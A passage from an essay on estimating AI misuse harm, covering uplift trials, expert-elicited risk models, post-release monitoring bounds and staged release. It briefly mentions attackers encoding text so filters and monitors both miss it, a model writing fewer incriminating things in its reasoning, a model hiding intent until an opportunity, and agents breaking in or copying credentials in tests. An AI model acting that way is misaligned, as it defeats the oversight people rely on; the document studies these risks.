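Longer tasks would improve the upper end of the ranges, but they are expensive to prepare. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Thirty such tasks with four attempts each would cost about $1 million. A large AI company could easily afford that, but Lee doubts that enough experienced programmers would take several weeks away from their jobs.

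The models may also outgrow new tasks quickly. In March 2026, Cotra guessed that agents would have a time horizon of more than 100 hours on METR's kind of software task by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Mythos Preview was the last model METR added to its time-horizon chart. In November, METR's researchers published a broader assessment of models' ability to help with AI research, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

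## From harmful output to harm in the world

Suppose testers knew exactly how often a model helps people who ask it for something harmful. They still wouldn't know how much harm it would do. Somebody has to ask, the answer has to make a difference to what that person can do, every other safeguard has to fail, and the attempt has to cause damage. For deliberate misuse, the expected harm in a year is

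$$H=A\times q\times h\times s\times D.$$

Here $A$ is the number of attempts, counted as the number of times someone asks the model for help with the harm. The harm rate among those requests is $q$, the only factor that tests of a model's outputs measure. The chance that the help turns a failure into a success is $h$, the chance that all the remaining safeguards fail is $s$, and $D$ is the average damage from a success.

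*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) sets out a similar chain for organisations deciding whether to deploy an AI system. Each factor has to be conditional on the earlier ones. Thieves who get past a bank's fraud checks are probably more skilled than most and may steal more, so $D$ has to be the average for those thieves, not for everyone who tries. Srivastava also warns that $A$ changes in response to the system and its safeguards. Accidents need a separate calculation, and so does harm from a system that works as intended.

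Most safety benchmarks measure only $q$. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests a model passes. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. In tests, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests involving self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones, about twice the rate. But hateful requests were nearly three times as common in WildChat, so the model would answer about seven of them per 100,000 conversations, compared with one about self-harm. This correction adds $A$ but still leaves out $h$, $s$ and $D$. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

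### How the ranges multiply

As an invented example, suppose people make 10,000 attempts a year and testers know $q$ to be exactly 1%. The best guesses for $h$ and $s$ are 10% each, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is then $1 million a year.

Suppose that the best guess for each of the four uncertain factors could be off by a factor of three in either direction. If all four guesses are too low by that much, the true figure is $3^4=81$ times the estimate, or $81 million. If all four are too high, it is about $12,000. The top of the range is 6,561 times the bottom, even though the testers know the model's output rate exactly.

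If the errors are independent, some will probably be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors add like the sides of a right-angled triangle. If each factor's error follows a bell curve on that scale, with a 95% range of three times either way, the 95% range for the product is

$$3^{\sqrt4}=9$$

times either way, or from about $110,000 to $9 million.

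An analyst has to justify assuming independence. If one optimistic person supplied all four guesses, or if the guesses all came from the same few incidents, the errors may all be in the same direction. Without assuming the bell curves and independence, the analyst has to allow for the full 6,561-fold range.

### When safeguards fail together

The factor $s$ often covers several safeguards. Suppose that a developer has a filter that blocks dangerous answers and a monitor that suspends suspicious accounts, and that each fails against 1% of attacks. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 0.01% of attacks get past both. This is correct only if the failures are independent. If nobody knows how they are related, all that follows is

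$$\max(0,\;p_a+p_b-1)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{both fail})\;\le\;\min(p_a,p_b).$$

If a filter and a monitor each miss 1% of attacks, the Fréchet bounds put the share that gets past both between 0 and 1%. The share is zero if each safeguard catches everything the other misses. It is 1% if every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the monitor, which could happen if both read the same text and an attacker writes in a code that neither can decode. If the failures were independent, an average of one in 10,000 attacks would get through, but the true average could be as high as 100. Adding a third safeguard that also misses 1% of attacks leaves the upper bound at 1%, although multiplying the three rates would give one in a million.

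Automated checks of AI agents can overlap heavily. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) applied several checks to 456 recorded runs of customer-service agents. A benchmark's own scoring and a separate monitor both flagged 161 of the runs, compared with the 93 expected if the two checks were independent. They also both passed 68 more runs than expected. Huang attributes the overlap to labels the two checks share, so their agreement adds little confirmation.

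To narrow the range for $s$, testers can attack both safeguards at once, but by the rule of three they would need about 30,000 attacks with no success to support a joint failure rate of 0.01%. They may be able to save effort by collecting attacks that already beat the filter. If the monitor stops all 299 attacks in such a collection, it probably misses at most 1% of them, which brings the joint rate down to 0.01%. This works only if the 299 are typical of the attacks that beat the filter, and attacks collected from last year may not be typical.

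### Trials of how much a model helps

Researchers estimate $h$ with uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. The largest trial in a physical laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

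Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The difference between the rates is more useful here because $h$ is also a difference. The results are consistent with the models raising the success rate by up to about seven percentage points.

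The range is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

The models seemed to help somewhat. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a very large effect unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so people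 who are better at using AI might have gained more. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.

A trial on computers had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The lower end of that interval is almost the same as the upper end of the laboratory trial's interval.

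The two results are compatible because answering a question about an experiment is different from carrying it out by hand. Someone who plans an attack needs to do both, so an analyst who used the computer result alone for $h$ would probably overstate how much the model helps a novice. Both trials may understate how much it helps other attackers. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not use them as well as they could have. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The right value of $h$ therefore depends on who makes the $A$ attempts.

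Even a good trial produces results late. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was under way, according to a post by one of the people who ran it (METR, 2026). Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The post proposes running large trials about every six months and using quicker tests in between. This is reasonable if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, but not if it has published the weights.

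### Risk models built on expert judgement

No trial can measure how many criminals will try an attack, or how much damage they will do. Analysts ask experts to estimate such factors, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for accidents at power plants. SaferAI, a non-profit, has applied this approach to cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which security experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed at one step, creating and installing malware. The experts started from a 25% chance without AI. They raised it to 30–35% for the models of the time, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks they considered.

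Later that year, SaferAI published models of nine complete attack scenarios. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, work through one in detail, in which criminal groups of about ten people hold small and medium-sized companies to ransom. The paper's estimate for a world without AI is 10 such groups, each making 200 attempts a year with a 6.4% chance of success. Each successful attack does about $0.8 million of damage, for a total of about $102 million a year.

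The inputs are themselves rough estimates. The researchers arrived at 10 groups by multiplying an assumed 700 criminal affiliates by assumed shares for group size, choice of victims, type of extortion and method of breaking in. They put the plausible range at 1 to 40 groups.

An error in the success rate can cancel out if the analyst uses the same rate to estimate the number of attempts. Past cases suggested three or four successful attacks per person a year, and dividing by a success rate of about 10% gave roughly 350 attempts per group. If that rate was too low, the number of attempts was too high by the same factor, so multiplying the two would still give the right number of successes. But the researchers settled on 200 attempts, mainly because of a separate estimate of how much work a group could handle, and multiplied this by the 6.4% success rate. That gave 13 successes per group a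 year, when the past cases implied about 35.

For attackers with full access to the best AI of late 2025, the researchers' 90% range for total damage is $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, a factor of about 200. The range would be much wider if errors didn't partly cancel in the simulation. For victims' recovery costs, which make up most of the damage, the tops of the four factors' 90% ranges are about 16, 8, 34 and 7 times the bottoms. If all four factors were at their extremes together, the highest estimate of recovery costs would be about 29,000 times the lowest. The simulation instead picks one expert at a time and draws each factor from that expert's range, which gives a ratio of about 225.

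To cover all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues based these ranges on estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five different security specialists. Nine human experts also assessed the ransomware scenario, and their estimates of how much AI raises the total risk were larger, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The 200-fold range leaves out this disagreement and any response by defenders, and it is based on the assumption that the AI's own safeguards stop nobody. In two scenarios, the simulated experts' figures implied that the AI of the time lowered the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges when estimating the risk with AI, which cut off the high values that had raised the average in the estimate without AI.

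Human experts' predictions can be far off too, as the Active Site trial showed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome, including virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The virologists' median was 40% and the superforecasters' was 16%.

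The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, also a factor of 200, even with the most extreme half of the answers left out. When the researchers asked them to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median rose only to 0.7%. Novices' laboratory skill is one factor among several, and some of the outbreaks would be accidents not involving novices.

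### Whether such numbers help anyone decide

Murray and colleagues argue that rough numbers are better than the current practice, in which companies mostly add safeguards when a model passes a capability threshold. That practice measures neither how large the risk is nor how much the safeguards reduce it. Published estimates for each factor also let experts see exactly where they disagree, and some evidence suggests this helps. After Parry and colleagues showed forecasters the trial's results and one another's predictions, the forecasters' estimates of the outbreak risk moved much closer together. The new estimates weren't necessarily more accurate, since people also converge when they copy each other.

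*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial in which Anthropic measured an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, such results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. They also say that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants, which is too few for the second decimal place to be meaningful.

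Srivastava is on the sceptical side. *R-BED* produces no overall risk score and does not convert deaths or lost rights into money to add them to financial losses. Where no distribution of losses can be defended, Srivastava would describe a severe but plausible scenario, without attaching a probability, and ask whether the organisation could withstand it. Where the evidence is too thin even for an upper bound, the assessor should say so. This approach seems right for a pandemic, where multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss gives a figure of little use to a decision-maker. Murray and colleagues share some of these doubts. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and acknowledge that they didn't model extreme losses separately.

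For more ordinary harms, even a wide range can be enough to decide whether some measures are worth buying. Suppose a measure would halve the ransomware losses in SaferAI's example, where the range is $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. If it costs $1 million a year, it is worth buying anywhere in that range. If it costs $50 million, it is worth buying only if the losses exceed $100 million, and the range includes values well below and well above that. With only a single figure of $102 million, the measure would seem to just about pay for itself, and readers couldn't tell how uncertain that is.

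Comparisons are easier still, because the factors that two options share cancel out. If a new filter halves $q$ and nothing else changes, it halves the expected harm, whatever the values of $A$, $h$, $s$ and $D$. In practice something else usually does change, because attackers can switch to another model. Reflection, the developer of Beam, tried to allow for this by comparing novices who planned a hypothetical biological attack using Beam with others who used Kimi K3, a rival model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company used the result as one input when assessing how much risk the release would add. But the trial was small, its result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

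## How monitoring after release narrows the range

Once the public is using a model, the developer can count harms in real conversations instead of forecasting them. Suppose that a monitor reads all 100 million conversations in the first month with a detection sensitivity of 10%. People check everything it flags and find no real harm. Dividing the rule of three by the sensitivity, as for an imperfect grader, gives an upper bound on the harm rate of

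$$\frac{3}{0.1\times 100{,}000{,}000}=\frac{3}{10{,}000{,}000},$$

or 30 harmful conversations a month. The 10,000 clean tests before release gave a bound of 30,000. The monitor misses nine harms in ten, but it reads 10,000 times as many conversations, so the bound is a thousand times tighter. The developer also needs no linking assumption for that month, because these conversations are the deployment distribution.

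A sensitivity of 10% is plausible because a monitor for so much traffic has to flag very few harmless conversations. The AI judge in the *SARSteer* check wrongly flagged 13.7% of safe responses. At that rate, the monitor here would raise nearly 14 million false alarms a month. If the developer raises the threshold until the monitor wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 10,000, people will have about 10,000 conversations a month to read, but the monitor will miss more real harms.

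### What the bound depends on

The bound is only as good as the figure for sensitivity. The table shows the result of the same clean month for four values.

| Detection sensitivity | Upper bound, harmful conversations a month |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |

If only one harm in 10,000 comes to light, a quiet month with 100 million conversations is worth no more than 10,000 clean tests.

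A developer can estimate the monitor's sensitivity by planting known examples of the harm in the traffic it reads. If the monitor flags two of 20, the best guess is 10%, but the developer can be 95% confident only that the sensitivity is above 1.8%. Using 1.8% instead of 10% raises the bound from 30 to about 170, and the guaranteed confidence for the two steps together is only 90%. As with any grader, the sensitivity estimate also holds only for harms that resemble the planted examples.

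Some harms aren't visible in the conversation. A monitor without access to a patient's weight can't tell a dangerous dose from a safe one, and the hospital staff who treat the patient may never ask about a chatbot. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) deals with the related problem of monitoring a system with proxy measures before the true outcomes are known. If outcomes take three months to appear, a lack of reported harm from the latest three months of use isn't evidence that this use was harmless.

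The bound also describes only the past month. It applies to the next month only if the model and the way people use it stay much the same, and a new jailbreak can change how people use it within days.

### Checking the data as they arrive

A developer that monitors its model will check the count of harms every day, and repeated checking makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable, as it does significance tests. If the developer recalculates the ordinary 95% upper bound after every conversation, then by the time the expected number of harms reaches about eight, there is already about an 11% chance that at least one reported bound was below the true rate.

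A confidence sequence, an idea that *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) traces to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967, solves this problem. It is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2,\dots$, one after each observation, with a guarantee for all of them at once:

$$\Pr\nolimits_P\big(\theta(P)\in C_t\ \text{for every } t\ge 1\big)\;\ge\;0.95 .$$

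An honest interval has to hold for every possibility $P$ that the assumptions allow. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) shows how to build a sequence of such intervals from bets. Here is a simple version for a rare harm, assuming for now that the monitor detects every case.

Someone bets against the claim that the harm rate is $p$, starting with a stake of 1. Each clean conversation multiplies the stake by $(1-p/2)/(1-p)$, which is slightly above one, and each harmful conversation halves it. If the rate really is $p$, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

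$$p\cdot\tfrac12+(1-p)\cdot\frac{1-p/2}{1-p}=1.$$

By a result called Ville's inequality, the stake in a fair game has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore rule out a rate $p$ as soon as the bet against it reaches 20, whenever that happens. After $n$ conversations with $k$ harms, the stake is about $e^{np/2}/2^k$, so the upper bound is

$$p\;\le\;\frac{2(\ln 20+k\ln 2)}{n}\;\approx\;\frac{6+1.4k}{n}.$$

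If monitoring has detected no harms, a bound that allows the developer to look at any time is $6/n$, twice the rule of three. At 10% sensitivity, this raises the bound from 30 harmful conversations a month to 60, a small increase for that flexibility. After ten detected harms, the bound is about $20/n$, compared with $17/n$ for a single planned look. A developer that needs a bound only while its record stays clean can still use $3/n$, because that bound can fail only if a clean run lasts for $3/p$ conversations, which has a 5% chance.

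When harms are common, this version's bound settles about 39% above the observed rate and never gets closer. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) describes the same weakness in sequences built from a single straight-line boundary, and develops more refined ones. With any refinement, the developer still needs a stable rate to predict next month, because when the rate drifts, the accumulated count measures its past average.

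### When the developer updates the model

Developers change their models often, and a record of no detected harm applies only to the version that was monitored. Suppose a developer releases a new version every month for a year, and the monitor with 10% sensitivity finds no harm in 1.2 billion conversations. The pooled record bounds the average rate across the 12 versions at 2.5 in 100 million. But one version could account for all the undetected harm, so the bound for the latest version is 12 times as high, or 3 in 10 million, the same as the bound from its own month of data.

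To carry over more evidence, the developer has to assume something about how the versions are related. Zhao and colleagues worked through the case of a self-driving car, using the worst prior consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs. Their assessor starts 90% sure that version A is 100 times as safe as human drivers, measured by deaths per mile. After 69 million miles without a death, the assessor can be 95% sure that A is at least as safe as human drivers. The developer then replaces A with version B.

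If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no new miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is more than A needed from the start. B can need more than A because the assessor had a strong belief about A itself but has only the comparison to go on for B. More driving by A can even increase the assessor's small doubt about the update, because an extremely long clean record can fit the theory that A was exceptionally safe and B is not.

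Moving an unchanged system to new conditions raises the same difficulty. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. Their assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter and, for each season, 80% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 driving scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the worst-case confidence that the summer rate is below one in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer ones would. Further winter driving adds very little, because the assessor's beliefs about the two seasons limit how much winter evidence can raise the confidence.

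An eight-to-one ratio is much better than starting again, but these numbers depend on the 90% and the 80%. A chatbot developer might defend such figures after a small change to the model's instructions, but would have a much weaker case after retraining that gives the model new abilities.

### What cars and medicines show

Driverless cars have the best-documented record of this kind. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating a death rate of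 about that level to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by then.

Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly RAND's figure, and it shows how quickly public use can supply evidence that testing couldn't. The evidence is now strong for common harms: Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its published figures also imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. If the human figure is right, the 95% range for the reduction in these serious crashes is about 85% to 99%.

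Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even with no deaths Waymo would only just meet the 95% standard. A single death would raise the distance needed to meet it from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

Waymo's record has the weaknesses described above. The company pools its software releases, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. The comparison excludes freeways, and Waymo's current cities get hardly any snow. The human figures are also uncertain because, according to US road safety officials, police never hear about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries. Waymo corrects its comparison for the missing injury crashes but makes no such correction for serious injuries.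 An outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favoured the cars, finding 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The trials of RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, were too small to establish a rare harm. Five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 others developed intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, but chance could easily explain the difference. American regulators licensed the vaccine in August 1998. By July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of the condition. Health officials suspended the vaccine's use, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later studies estimated the extra risk at roughly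 one in 10,000 infants, which would mean about one extra case among the vaccinated infants in the trials.

The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants and found no increase in the risk of intussusception. Surveillance after release found one extra case for every 20,000 to 100,000 infants. These cases could be detected because intussusception puts infants in hospital, usually within two weeks of a dose, so doctors could connect it to the vaccine. Harm from a chatbot's bad advice is much harder to trace back to the chatbot.

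### Building confidence from safe operation

A developer has to decide how widely to release a model before the model has the record of safe use that would justify that release. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much further use a record without failures can justify.

Strigini and Povyakalo's worst-case method starts from $P$, the probability an assessor gives to the system having no dangerous fault. The worst-case chance of a future mishap then depends only on $P$ and the ratio of future use to past use. For a required level of confidence, this gives a "confidence horizon" of $k$ times the past use. If $P=0.92$ and the assessor wants 95% confidence that no mishap will occur, $k=5$, so a fleet of constant size that has run safely for two months can run for another ten.

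A growing fleet uses up its horizon sooner. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time. After $t$ years, the horizon $h$ satisfies $(t+h)^2=(k+1)t^2$, so

$$h=\big(\sqrt{k+1}-1\big)\,t .$$

For $k=5$, a safe year supports about one and a half more years instead of five. In one example, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, and the horizon immediately drops to ten months. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

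Use of a popular chatbot may grow even faster. If total use doubles at regular intervals, the same reasoning gives a horizon of $\log_2(k+1)$ doublings, or about 2.6 for $k=5$. If use doubles every six months, the horizon is about 15 months, no matter how long the clean record becomes.

A monitor that misses some harms shortens the horizon, because a clean record then rules out less. The horizon is proportional to the monitor's sensitivity, so if the monitor detects 10% of harms and use stays constant, two months with no detected harm support one more month instead of ten.

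The method depends heavily on $P$. To be 95% confident of no failures over as much future use as the assessor has already seen, $P$ has to be 82%. For 100 times as much future use, $P$ has to be about 95%, so the record adds almost nothing. Bishop and colleagues think it is reasonable to believe substantially in zero faults for a heavy truck in a mine, but not for a car on public roads. A general chatbot is closer to the car. Where that belief isn't reasonable, they instead assume some confidence that the failure rate is very low, which works only over a short initial period. The first users also bear a risk that no operating record can yet justify.

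The calculation also treats uses as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines assessors who doubt this. If the system may be perfect, failure-free runs can't lower an assessor's confidence in a bound on its failure rate, but doubt about independence limits how high that confidence can rise. Such doubt seems reasonable for a chatbot, since a million conversations may pass without failure because nobody has yet found a trick that makes it fail.

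### What AI developers report

AI developers publish much less about harm in use than Waymo does. OpenAI's comparison of forecast and observed misbehaviour is unusual because it gives rates for real conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This figure estimates how many users may have been at risk, but not how often ChatGPT's answers increased that risk.

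Developers more often publish individual cases than rates. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both report on accounts they have banned for misuse such as fraud or hacking. These reports show that a kind of misuse happens, but readers can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many cases the companies missed. Even a deliberate search of complete records can miss cases, as when Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests at first missed one of the four break-ins.

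Outside the companies, the AI Incident Database collects cases mainly from news coverage and volunteers' submissions, so its totals depend on what journalists choose to cover. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Both laws cover only severe events, and developers can report only the incidents they know about.

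Nobody has a good estimate of the share of AI harms that such systems miss. In medicine, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. If 6% of a chatbot's harms were reported, a month without any reports would still give an upper bound of about 50 harmful conversations. The share reported is probably smaller for chatbots, since doctors have a professional duty to look out for side effects and chatbot users don't.

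Harms are hard to monitor partly because different people see different parts of them. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that internal teams have the deepest access to a system, while users and outside researchers may notice behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. For example, the developer can read a conversation about medicines but usually doesn't know what the user then took, and the family who knows what happened may never have seen the conversation.

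Incident records also need to distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the log cautiously. An AI developer would create the same problem by counting needless refusals and harmful answers together as "safety errors".

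### Catastrophes and near misses

For a catastrophe, waiting for events is unacceptable, and a short period without one proves little. If a model has been in use for a month without helping anyone start a pandemic, and everyone would have noticed if it had, the upper bound on the rate is three in 100 million conversations. At that rate, the chance of at least one such event in the next month would be 95%. Bringing that chance down to 5% would take about 58 months without an event, nearly five years, with the same model and the same use, and the public would be exposed to the risk throughout.

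Safety engineers watch for precursors, events that could have led to an accident but didn't. For decades, aviation authorities have required airlines to report serious incidents, and Bishop and colleagues note that accident rates have fallen continuously over that time. For an AI model, a precursor might be an answer about pathogens that a filter blocked at the last moment, or an agent that tried to copy credentials and failed.

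Precursors are common enough to count, but counting them doesn't by itself tighten the bound on catastrophes. Let $a$ be the rate of precursors and $c$ the chance that a precursor leads to a catastrophe, so that the catastrophe rate is $ac$. Suppose that a developer sees $m$ precursors in $n$ conversations and none leads to a catastrophe. Then $a$ is about $m/n$, and the rule of three puts $c$ below $3/m$. Multiplying the two gives

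$$\frac{m}{n}\times\frac{3}{m}=\frac{3}{n},$$

which is the bound the developer already had from seeing no catastrophe.

To do better, the developer needs separate evidence about $c$, which it could get by replaying precursors in a sealed copy of the system to see whether the remaining safeguards hold. Suppose there are 100 precursors a month and none of 3,000 replays ends in a simulated catastrophe. That puts $c$ below 0.1%, so the developer would expect at most about 0.1 catastrophes a month instead of three. A 10% monthly chance of a pandemic would still be intolerable.

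Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations can supply evidence about deaths years before the cars have driven enough miles to measure a fatality rate. But they cover only the kinds of crashes that human drivers have, and the software may cause other kinds.

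Replays also depend on estimates of events that didn't happen. As Salako and Muhammad explain, a safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't show that braking was necessary, so an analyst has to simulate what would have happened if it hadn't braked. Similarly, whether a blocked answer would have helped someone build a weapon depends on that person's skill and intentions, which the developer can only guess.

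The link between precursors and catastrophes can also change, so a falling count of near misses is weak evidence of safety. If a developer trains its model against the signs that its monitors look for, the signs may become rarer while the danger stays the same. This worry is not only theoretical, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra writes fewer incriminating things in its reasoning.

A single near miss can be strong evidence of danger. After the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, for example, researchers had a specific behaviour to reproduce and to look for in newer models. But some catastrophes may come without warning. A model waiting for a good opportunity to cause harm would avoid small violations. If someone obtains working instructions for a pathogen, the developer may see only one suspicious conversation before that person continues in a private laboratory.

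## How regulators could use stated ranges

Only public use can produce the evidence that would narrow the range most, so a regulator deciding on a release has to use the range that testing supports. In the running example, testing found no harm in 10,000 conversations, which puts the upper bound on the harm rate at 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 harmful conversations a month at full use. This assumes for now that the tests resemble real use and that the grader misses nothing. If the regulator will tolerate 300 harmful conversations a month, the range runs from zero to 100 times the limit.

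### Three rules applied to one clean test

The simplest rule is to allow the release only if the upper bound is below the limit, here 3 in a million. The developer would need a million tests without a failure instead of 10,000. Any model whose true harm rate is above the limit would have less than a 5% chance of passing. But the rule would also stop many acceptable models. A model with a true rate of half the limit has only a 22% chance of passing, and a model with a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance.

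A regulator could instead compare expected costs. Suppose a harmful conversation does $10,000 of damage on average, and each month of delay costs the public $5 million in lost benefits. The regulator then needs an expected number of harmful conversations, which requires a prior belief as well as the test result. Under the worst-case Bayesian calculation, an assessor who was 90% sure before the test that the model never does the harm would expect at most 390 harmful conversations a month, or $3.9 million of damage, and would release the model. An assessor who was 50% sure would have to allow for up to 2,800, or $28 million, and would wait.

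Kaur gives a general form of this rule. Let $O_0$ be the odds before the test that the model is dangerous, $\Lambda_0$ the likelihood ratio of the clean test, and $L$ the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of a needless delay. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if

$$O_0\,\Lambda_0\;\le\;\frac{1}{L}.$$

With $L=100$ and a harm rate of 1%, a regulator who starts from even odds needs Kaur's 915 clean prompts, while one who starts 90% sure that the model is acceptable needs only about 480. When harms are rare, a clean test barely changes the odds, so the regulator's conclusion depends almost entirely on the starting odds.

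When nobody can defend any starting odds, the regulator can limit exposure. With the same costs, a full release could lose up to $295 million a month ($300 million of damage less $5 million of benefits), while a refusal could forgo $5 million. Suppose the regulator allows a share $\delta$ of normal use. Its largest possible regret, meaning its loss compared with the best choice in hindsight, is smallest when

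$$295\,\delta=5\,(1-\delta),$$

so $\delta$ is one in 60, or about 1.7 million conversations a month. Manski proposed a similar policy for medicines in 2009, under which regulators would permit limited sales of a new drug while its trials continued. Limited use also produces evidence, which a refusal does not.

### Releasing in stages

A staged rule makes each release small enough that the harm would be tolerable even if the true rate were at the upper bound. If $U$ is the upper bound and $H$ is the number of harms the regulator will tolerate in a stage, the stage can contain

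$$N=\frac{H}{U}$$

conversations. With $U$ at 3 in 10,000 and $H$ at 300, the first stage is a million conversations, or 1% of normal use for a month. Suppose that a monitor with a detection sensitivity of 50% reads them all and that people who check its flags find no real harm. The upper bound falls to $3/(0.5\times1{,}000{,}000)$, or 6 in a million, and the next stage can be 50 million conversations.

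| Stage | Upper bound at the start | Conversations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 10,000 | 1 million |
| 2 | 6 in a million | 50 million |
| 3 | 1.2 in 10 million | 2.5 billion |

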